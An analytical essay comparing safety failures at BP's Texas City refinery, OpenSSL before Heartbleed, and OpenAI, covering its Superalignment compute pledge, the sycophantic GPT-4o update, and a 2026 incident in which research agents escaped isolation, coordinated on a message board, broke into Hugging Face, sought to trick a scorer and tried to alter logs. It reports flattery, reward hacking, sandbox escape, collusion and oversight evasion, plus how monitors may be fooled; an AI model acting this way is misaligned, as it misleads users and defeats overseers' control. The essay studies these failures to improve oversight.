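In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". But leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's leaders considered intervening further at Texas City, then decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

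The same measure influenced how BP spent its safety money. In 2004 the refinery greatly expanded a programme in which employees watched one another work and reported unsafe behaviour. They made 48,000 observations that year, but the programme seldom covered equipment or management. Until 2003, bonuses depended partly on finishing process-safety tasks. After BP removed that condition, the completion rate fell, from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Restoring the condition would have cost very little.

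A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found the same confusion across BP's five American refineries. As Izundu reported, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel also warned that a long period without a process accident can make people complacent (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Any organisation whose worst failures are rare faces this difficulty, because its record will look good until one happens.

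### How much of the explosion money explains

BP denied that budget cuts had harmed safety. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that a spokesman cited the company's own investigation, which had not identified funding as a root cause.

The Baker panel was more cautious, saying that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety to save costs (passage reproduced in Spewing Forth, a blog, 2007). CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported this as finding no evidence of intentional scrimping, which is more favorable to BP than the panel's wording. The panel also said that BP had not always provided the resources that strong process safety required. BP's intent matters for blame, but it doesn't change the fact that one operator had too much to do.

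Some of the causes would have needed little money to fix. BP had put the trailers near the unit for convenience. The same stack had released flammable material eight times since 1994, but managers treated only two of the releases as safety incidents. The refinery had software that could report when equipment ran outside its limits, but nobody had turned on the reporting or set an upper limit for the level in the tower. Two technicians who knew the unit well were working elsewhere on the site that morning.

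Even so, the cuts probably made the disaster much more likely. A second operator might have noticed that nothing was leaving the tower. A flare with a large enough drum would probably have contained the release even if nobody had noticed. The refinery alone made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, so the company was not poor. The plant was short of money because executives elsewhere had decided how much it could spend.

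### What the repairs left undone

After the explosion, BP said it would spend $1 billion on the refinery over five years, more than four times the extra maintenance spending a 2002 study had recommended. In September 2005 it settled with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. BP paid a fine of $21 million, then a record, and agreed to hire an independent auditor and carry out all of the auditor's feasible recommendations.

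OSHA inspected the refinery again between May and October 2009. OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* lists 709 alleged failures, for which the agency proposed a new record fine of $87.4 million.

| What OSHA alleged | Instances | Proposed fine |
|---|---|---|
| Did not apply the agreed standard for automatic safety systems | 242 | $50.8 million |
| Did not complete agreed studies of pressure-relief devices | 28 | $5.9 million |
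| New violations: faults in individual relief devices | 411 | $28.8 million |
| New violations: procedures without operating limits | 28 | $2.0 million |

The first two rows cover the 270 problems that BP had agreed to fix in 2005. Four more workers had died at the refinery since the explosion, one of them when the top blew off a pressure vessel.

BP contested every citation and said it had taken significant steps to improve process safety, according to EHS Today's *BP Texas City Refinery Contests OSHA Citations* (2009). BP also said the dispute was already before an independent review commission, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*. Keith Casey, the refinery's manager, called its efforts "among the most strenuous and comprehensive that the refining industry has ever seen" in a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2009).

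BP had some grounds for this reply, since the U.S. Department of Labor later acknowledged that the company had made improvements at the plant before the 2009 inspection. But in 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million over the 270 uncorrected items, nearly 90% of what OSHA had proposed for them. Convenience Store News' *BP Agrees to $13M Settlement With OSHA* reports a second settlement. A company can settle to end a dispute, so the payments don't prove every allegation, but BP would have had little reason to pay so much if most of the allegations were baseless.

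The total of 709 is larger than the number of separate causes, because it includes hundreds of instances of four kinds of failure. For example, one faulty method for checking relief devices could affect hundreds of them. That would be a common cause in Shewhart's sense, and repairing the devices one at a time would not fix it. Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, took this view in Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Slammed with $87 Million Penalty, Largest OSHA Fine Ever* (2009), saying that the refinery still had a "systemic safety problem".

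Two of the four kinds of failure had also contributed to the explosion. Budget cuts had delayed a study of the relief valves on the unit that exploded, and nobody had set an upper limit for the level in its tower. In 2009 OSHA found that BP still had unfinished relief studies and procedures without limits. Automatic safety systems can be expensive, so a shortage of money or engineers might explain some of the 242 instances in the first row. It is a poor explanation for the missing limits, because an engineer who understands the equipment can write its limits into a procedure without buying anything.

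### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

A modest amount of money seems to have done much more for OpenSSL, free software that encrypts internet connections. In 2014, a large share of the world's secure websites used it. On 7 April that year, its developers disclosed a flaw that became known as Heartbleed.

The flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the secret key that protected the site's traffic. The faulty code had been in released versions for two years.

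Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote after the disclosure that the project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned most of its income from consulting, and only one developer worked on it full time. Marquess thought it needed at least six. Consulting clients usually want a new feature or help with a product, so their money paid for little review of old code.

Within weeks, about a dozen technology companies had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for software they all relied on. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code. The project also published rules for handling security flaws and a release policy that set how long it would support each version. A second team member now had to review every change.

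A review rule is easy to write, but it needs a second person with the time and skill to review code. With only one full-time developer, the rule might have become a formality, like the nurses' double-checks. The money made the rule workable. But without the rule and the audit, the new developers might have spent their time on features, and nobody would have been much more likely to find old mistakes.

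The history of the flaw suggests that the process deserves much of the credit. Someone had reviewed the faulty code before OpenSSL accepted it, and one more reader might have missed the mistake too. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that free testing tools could find Heartbleed within hours, but OpenSSL still needed someone with time to set up such tests and keep running them.

As with Windows, it is hard to measure how much safer OpenSSL became, because Heartbleed led many more people to look for flaws. The new rules did not stop all serious mistakes. In November 2022 the project fixed two high-severity memory errors in code it had added after the reforms.

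By 2025 OpenSSL was in a much stronger position than in 2014, with paid staff, two organisations supporting it and a new version every April and October. The April 2025 version, which was promised five years of support, added encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. In January 2026 the project fixed twelve flaws, all reported by AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with AI. Some had been in the code since the 1990s, so they had remained through the audit and more than a decade of better funding. The rule that each new change be reviewed would not have caught those older flaws, because they predated it.

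### When money is the remedy

The two cases suggest that money is the remedy when people know what to do but lack the means to do it. The best evidence of a shortage is a request made before the failure, because afterwards almost anyone can claim to have been short of money. There were many such requests at Texas City. The evidence for OpenSSL is weaker, since Marquess made his best-known appeal after Heartbleed, but a project with one full-time developer was plainly short of people.

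An investigator should apply the test to each missing safeguard separately, because too little money may explain only some of them. At Texas City, the second operator, the simulators and the flare pass the test, since people had proposed them and managers had decided not to pay for them. The trailers and the unexamined releases fail it, because BP could have moved the trailers or investigated the releases with the money it had, and a larger budget would probably not have led it to do either.

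If a lack of money was the obstacle, then once the money arrives, people should finish the work they couldn't do before. In 2009, the number of relief studies still outstanding was better evidence about the refinery's safety than the amount BP had spent.

Too little money can cause a safety failure even at a rich company, if executives keep money from the people who need it. In that case, a one-off grant is a weak remedy, because the next round of cuts can take it away. BP's leaders ordered the 2005 cuts after three fatal or costly accidents in a single year, and over the objections of the man who ran the site. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on OSHA to make companies assess how budget cuts, mergers and staff reductions would affect safety, which would change the process companies use to decide what to spend.

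## OpenAI from 2023 to 2025: promised compute and the GPT-4o update

At Texas City, BP's executives refused safety spending that staff had requested internally. OpenAI publicly promised resources for safety research in 2023, but people familiar with the research team later said managers had turned down the team's requests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. This time, the company promised to change how it tests and approves its models.

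### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says that the company had no way of doing this. Its existing methods depended on people judging what a system did, and people can't reliably judge a system much smarter than they are.

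OpenAI therefore lacked the knowledge it needed and proposed to spend on research. The plan needed a lot of computing power, or compute, because the team hoped to build an AI system about as good as a human researcher and then run it at huge scale to do much of the remaining work.

OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. It called the new team for this work its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the new team's work would be in addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

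Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got a much smaller share in the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. It could ask for more chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused. The team published research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

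Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but two people made similar complaints under their own names. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Saunders (2024), a former employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. All of these people may have had reason to blame management for the team's slow progress, but their accounts agree that the team had trouble getting resources.

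Kahn's sources disagree about when the team's compute shortage started. Most of those who addressed the timing said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the majority are right, the team's share depended more on Sutskever's influence than on the public pledge.

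This looks like a real shortage of resources, since the team asked for something specific and managers refused it. As at Texas City, the company had the resources but used them elsewhere. The harm from the shortage is much harder to assess, because nobody can know whether the experiments that were not run would have worked.

More safety researchers left after the team's leaders did. Fortune (2024) named eight who had gone by August 2024, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which compares AI developers, advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety team capacity.

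### Why outsiders could not check it

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In July 2024 five senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

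OpenAI had some grounds for this answer, because it had never promised all the compute to one team. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) overstated the pledge by describing it as 20% of the company's computing resources for Superalignment. But Altman's version was also broader than the original pledge, which covered only superintelligence. OpenAI had treated the safety of existing products as separate work.

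The amount was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it makes the pledge and doubles that number every year. Over four years it has 1.5 million chip-years of computing, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

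| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years for safety over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all the company's chips, every year | 300,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the original chips, every year | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original chips, every year | 20,000 | 1.3% |

The pledge is 15 times as large under the first reading as under the last. Many people understood it the first way, though that reading fits OpenAI's wording least well, since OpenAI limited the pledge to compute it had already secured.

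To check even the smallest amount, an outsider would need to know how many chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, what it had used them for, and which work counted as safety. Deciding what counts as safety is difficult even for an honest company, because some work has more than one purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but also helps make it usable for customers, so a company could count all, some or none of that training as safety work.

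The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still supply most of the compute near the end and claim to have kept its promise, even if Superalignment received very little. The pledge would have been easier to check if OpenAI had specified a number of chip-hours for each quarter, defined which work counted and let an auditor see the records.

### Counting safety staff

The number of people working on safety is nearly as hard to establish. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gave one of the few estimates in March 2026. When the main AI developers declined to give her figures, Olson turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence company in London.

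Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000, according to the version of the column in Mint.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included researchers on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but it would have missed employees who don't describe their work online. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the figures were too low, but none gave a better figure. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number, because all its key teams work on safety.

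This objection is reasonable. NUMMI's production workers set their own work methods, so counting its industrial engineers would have been a poor way to judge the plant. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes similarly saw a possible benefit in OpenAI moving the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

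But a company's claim that everyone works on safety is almost impossible to test. At NUMMI, Adler could describe what the production workers did differently and Krafcik could compare the results. The AI companies' replies to Olson included neither kind of evidence.

Olson argues that the real measure of a company's commitment is where it puts its money, but commitment isn't the same as results. In one of her own examples, a core team of about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize. A small safety team might also achieve a great deal, and a large one might spend its time on tests that miss the important faults. The 3.4% is a reason to ask what the companies' safety staff lack, but it doesn't establish whether there are enough of them.

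### How an update made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI had plenty of people and tests in place when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, many of them for personal advice.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the decision to release the update. The independent developer Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a computer outage.

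OpenAI updates a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data.

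Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on thumbs-up ratings probably made the problem worse.

Another invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average.

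| Weight on pleasing users | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (one change) | 0.755 | 0.560 |
| 30% (two changes) | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| 45% (three changes) | 0.665 | 0.680 |

If each change adds 15 percentage points to the flattering answer, the honest answer stays ahead after any one or two changes but falls behind after all three. Testing each change separately, however many times, would not reveal this.

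### The checks it passed

OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly focused on harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

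OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If training had taught the model to earn approval through flattery, the test was likely to count the flattery as an improvement. Like the redundant check in the table of escaped defects, the test had the same weakness as an earlier step, in this case training. Testing more users in the same way would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

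OpenAI's expert testers provided a more independent check by talking to each new model and relying partly on their own judgement. Some said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back a model with good test results. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

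OpenAI already had a board committee with the power to delay launches over safety concerns, as Fortune (2024) reported seven months earlier. OpenAI did not mention the committee in either of its explanations. The committee is unlikely to have helped unless someone recognised the testers' doubts as a safety concern and passed them on. Unlike NUMMI's workers, who had a cord to pull, OpenAI's testers could only report their impressions and hope managers would act on them.

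The GPT-4o update's sycophancy was mainly due to a faulty process, not missing knowledge. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI hadn't made their work part of its release tests. A staff shortage might explain some of the delay in adding that work, but not why managers overruled the testers they had.

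### Whether more time would have helped

Two weeks before the update, OpenAI faced claims that it was rushing its safety tests. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised a Financial Times report that the company had cut testing time from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its safety practices were still rigorous and that the description wasn't very fair, and pointed to a new version of its policy on catastrophic risks. The policy didn't directly answer the claim about testing time, since a policy can be thorough even if the people carrying it out have only a few days.

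The Decoder had mentioned similar reports in 2024, which said OpenAI rushed the original GPT-4o through safety testing in one week. If both claims are right, OpenAI was completing some of its testing within days well before 2025.

The evidence linking the flattery to this shorter testing is weak. OpenAI didn't state in its explanations how long it tested the April update. The testers had also noticed something wrong before the release, so they didn't need more time to raise the alarm. More time might have let them work out what was bothering them, or let OpenAI write a test for sycophancy, but only if managers had taken their doubts seriously enough to investigate.

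After releasing the update, OpenAI needed only two days of monitoring to see that the model was misbehaving. This suggests that feedback from more people, in their own words, was at least as important as a longer test. But OpenAI wrote in its first explanation that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user might enjoy a compliment on the first day but distrust the model after a week, and a short test would record only the enjoyment.

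The pace of releases may also have made it harder to hold back an update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. An extra week of testing for each update would take up about a tenth of the schedule, and managers may be reluctant to accept that delay for an update they consider small.

### What OpenAI promised to change

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. This removed the faulty model but did not change the process that had approved it. On 2 May the company listed several changes to that approval process.

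| What OpenAI promised | How it might have helped in April |
|---|---|
| Treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch | Managers would have had to consider the flattery before approving the update |
| Block launches on testers' judgement or indirect measures, even if A/B results are good | The testers' doubts could have been enough to stop the release |
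| Add tests for sycophancy to the release process | Staff would have had a measurement as well as an impression |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it | Users could have explained what bothered them |
| Improve its standard tests and A/B tests | OpenAI might have noticed that users' approval was misleading |
| Announce even small updates and explain their known limits | Users would have known that the model had changed |

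The first two changes matter most, because new tests achieve little if managers can ignore bad results. These changes also apply to faults that nobody has written a test for. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether a tester's doubts were serious enough to block a launch. If managers who wanted to release the model still made that decision, the new rule might change very little.

OpenAI had also promised earlier to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to change its training to steer models away from sycophancy. These measures are meant to prevent faults, whereas most of the May list is about finding them before release.

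Outsiders can check part of this more easily than the compute pledge. They can ask the old and new versions of ChatGPT the same questions, including some where the user is plainly wrong, and count how often each version agrees with the user. If the new version agrees less often, the model has become less sycophantic, but this wouldn't show whether better training or a stricter approval process was responsible. To test the approval process, outsiders would need OpenAI's records of launches it delayed because testers objected, even though the A/B results were good. Even one such delay would be better evidence that the process had changed than the addition of new tests.

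A chatbot that agrees too readily can do enough harm to justify such delays. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), a brief comparing the company's statements with its actions, responded to an article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

There is some evidence that OpenAI's testing had improved by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks the company first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its work with various outside testers. A broader set of tests is more likely to include one for a fault like sycophancy. However, OpenAI released the April 2025 update after some of its own testers had expressed doubts, and the ranking doesn't show whether managers would now stop a launch because of such doubts.

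## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025 although some of its testers had felt that something was off. In the summer of 2026, its staff again noticed signs of trouble but let the work continue, and as a result its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other models. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software weakness. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which use tools and can work alone for a long time. To see their full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and relied instead on isolating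 the agents from the internet and from one another.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes how the agents left messages for each other on a shared service for installing software, then used that service to escape their isolation and reach the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details they had found online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

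OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data were affected. It found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that the agents coordinated over several days on their message board. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent gave out about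 a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

### The chances to stop

OpenAI's staff had several opportunities to stop the agents, four of them before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
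| 27 June | An alert led responders to the message board and to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents had knocked out the shared service, and agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Cyber evaluations restarted |
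| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The problem began in training. On 8 May an agent without internet access got a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It tried and failed to reach them through the shared service. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. The research model was being trained at the time and could use both this message board and the internet. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced this improvised collaboration and probably made the agents more likely to try it again in July. Stopping in May could therefore have kept the model from learning the behaviour.

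The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was the clearest missed chance to prevent it. Responders had traced the activity to the right evaluation and knew that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. More monitoring would have added little to what they knew. OpenAI doesn't explain why the advice was to let the run continue. Perhaps the activity looked normal for a hacking test, or nobody on call felt entitled to stop one.

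A week later, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response still did not understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered, even though responders had found it on 27 June. So they treated the outage as a break-in to one service. Staff closed the holes they had found, but agents reached the internet again by another route within about a day of the restart. A longer pause would have helped only if someone had used it to attack the rebuilt service before the agents did.

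The break-in at Hugging Face was over by the time of the July alert, but faster action would still have protected OpenAI. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and they then gained more control over OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

Months before the break-in, staff reportedly warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its models during training. The claim comes from a New York Times report mentioned in *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. If the report is right, the missing monitoring resembles the safeguards that staff at Texas City requested but didn't get. The account is third-hand, though, and doesn't show whether the obstacle was money, computing power or a lack of interest.

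### Faults in the test

ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible. When OpenAI looked into this after the break-in, it found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

A test for stronger models needs some tasks that earlier models couldn't do, and a task that no model has solved may still be solvable. The danger came from giving such tasks to agents that rarely gave up and, in some cases, were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers get. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. In a post on the safety of models that work for long periods, OpenAI says that earlier models stopped when they ran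 into the limits of their environment, whereas a newer one often kept looking for a way around them.

Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the research model, and that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one of those runs went on. This tendency to cheat is a common cause in Shewhart's sense because it affects every agent that uses the model, so fixing security holes one at a time does not remove it.

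OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. But the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task, and attacked mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers. Either way, the agents were trying to earn credit without doing the work. If METR and Redwood are right, though, keeping the answers secret would not have prevented the attack, and OpenAI would also have to make its scorer harder to fool.

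METR and Redwood's evidence on motives is also limited. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in the time available, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

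OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators could say much about how the agents behaved in July, but they could not explain why OpenAI's staff had let the work continue in May and June.

A cheap change to the test might have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. With this setup, the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, which only required the agents to attack their assigned targets. Forlini notes that OpenAI did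 not publish the instructions its researchers gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how clearly they stated the limits.

### The four-part plan

OpenAI's report sets out a plan for security, monitoring, incident response and alignment, which here means training models to behave as their developers intend. The table sorts the main measures by type and matches them to the missed chances. Isolation counts as prevention because it can stop an attempt from becoming a break-in, although it doesn't make the agents less likely to try.

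| Measure | Type | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Security:** stricter isolation and fewer shared services | Prevention | Messages and internet access in May, and again on 8 July |
| **Security:** regular attacks on OpenAI's own defences, using its models | Appraisal | The restart on 7 July |
| **Security:** more sensors on research computers | Capacity spending on appraisal | The late detection on 19 July |
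| **Security:** a tool for stopping a whole group of tests quickly | Support for decision rights | The slow shutdown on 19 July |
| **Monitoring:** automated reading of agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests | Appraisal, with heavy capacity spending | The signs in May |
| **Monitoring:** staff on call day and night, with a deadline for pausing work | Decision rights, with some capacity spending | The advice on 27 June |
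| **Alignment:** training against cheating and unauthorised access | Prevention | What the model learned in May and June |
| **Alignment:** thresholds for intervening in a training run | Decision rights | The signs in May |
| **Alignment:** testing models that OpenAI uses only internally | Appraisal | The research model's behaviour before July |
| **Incident response:** fixed triggers for escalating warnings, and a list of teams to involve | Decision rights | Leaders' ignorance of the message board on 5 July |
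| **Incident response:** clear rules on who may pause work and approve its return | Decision rights | The advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July |

Most of OpenAI's measures change how people work rather than only adding capacity, though some are expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that securing its research systems has brought "great cost and delays".

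The deadline for pausing work could matter most. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they apparently needed one to stop it. Like the cord at NUMMI, the rule works only if staff trust managers not to punish them for using it, and pausing a large training run for a false alarm could be expensive.

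The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run in June if staff had applied it, since the alarm was real. But the alarm came from a security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its new system for reading agents' reasoning, so the rule may not cover such alarms. Staff could also dismiss an alert as false if they decided that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test was doing its job. OpenAI says it will define which behaviours require escalation, and much of the rule's value will depend on those definitions.

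The plan's rules on restarting work are less specific. OpenAI promises to clarify who approves a restart, but not what evidence that person must have. If OpenAI had required someone in July to try to break out of the rebuilt system before work restarted, the test might have exposed the second route.

The plan also has no step for finding impossible tasks before a test begins. OpenAI dealt with the immediate danger by disabling ExploitGym, but other tests and training exercises can have the same fault. The company says it tries to correct faulty training tasks, but that its training is too large to ensure every problem is solvable as intended. Training agents to stop and report impossible tasks is therefore more useful, and some of the plan's work on honesty may help with this.

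OpenAI's report focuses more on technology than on decisions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the planned technical steps good but saw little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. But it is hard to know whether new rules will fix the cause until OpenAI explains the advice of 27 June. Clearer rules would help staff who didn't know they could stop a run but might do little for those who were afraid to delay one.

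### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI claims that its new system for reading agents' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July.

By then, agents had already reached the internet, 76 hours before the break-in, and started rebuilding their message board, 60 hours before it. They also wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. OpenAI found that they had tried to alter their records, but that none of the attempts it saw had changed the logs its monitors would read. The claim is therefore plausible, and even rather modest, since a system that recognised the first unauthorised use of the internet could have given three days' warning.

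This is a weak test, however. OpenAI doesn't say in the report which activity the system would have flagged or how it checked. OpenAI also already knew what the agents had done, and a developer can easily build a detector for behavior it already knows about. A harder test would use incidents the system's designers had not seen, mixed with many harmless runs, and would count both misses and false alarms.

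If the system read a million harmless runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would spend 500 hours checking the 1,000 false alarms at 30 minutes each. A second stage that dismissed 99% of them would leave 10 alarms and five hours of work. To reduce this work, OpenAI's system has several stages, with simple detectors checking everything and more powerful AI investigators examining whatever the detectors find suspicious. But if the investigators are as easily fooled as the model that METR used, they may dismiss real alarms too. If an agent's explanation can fool every stage, the stages are less independent than they look.

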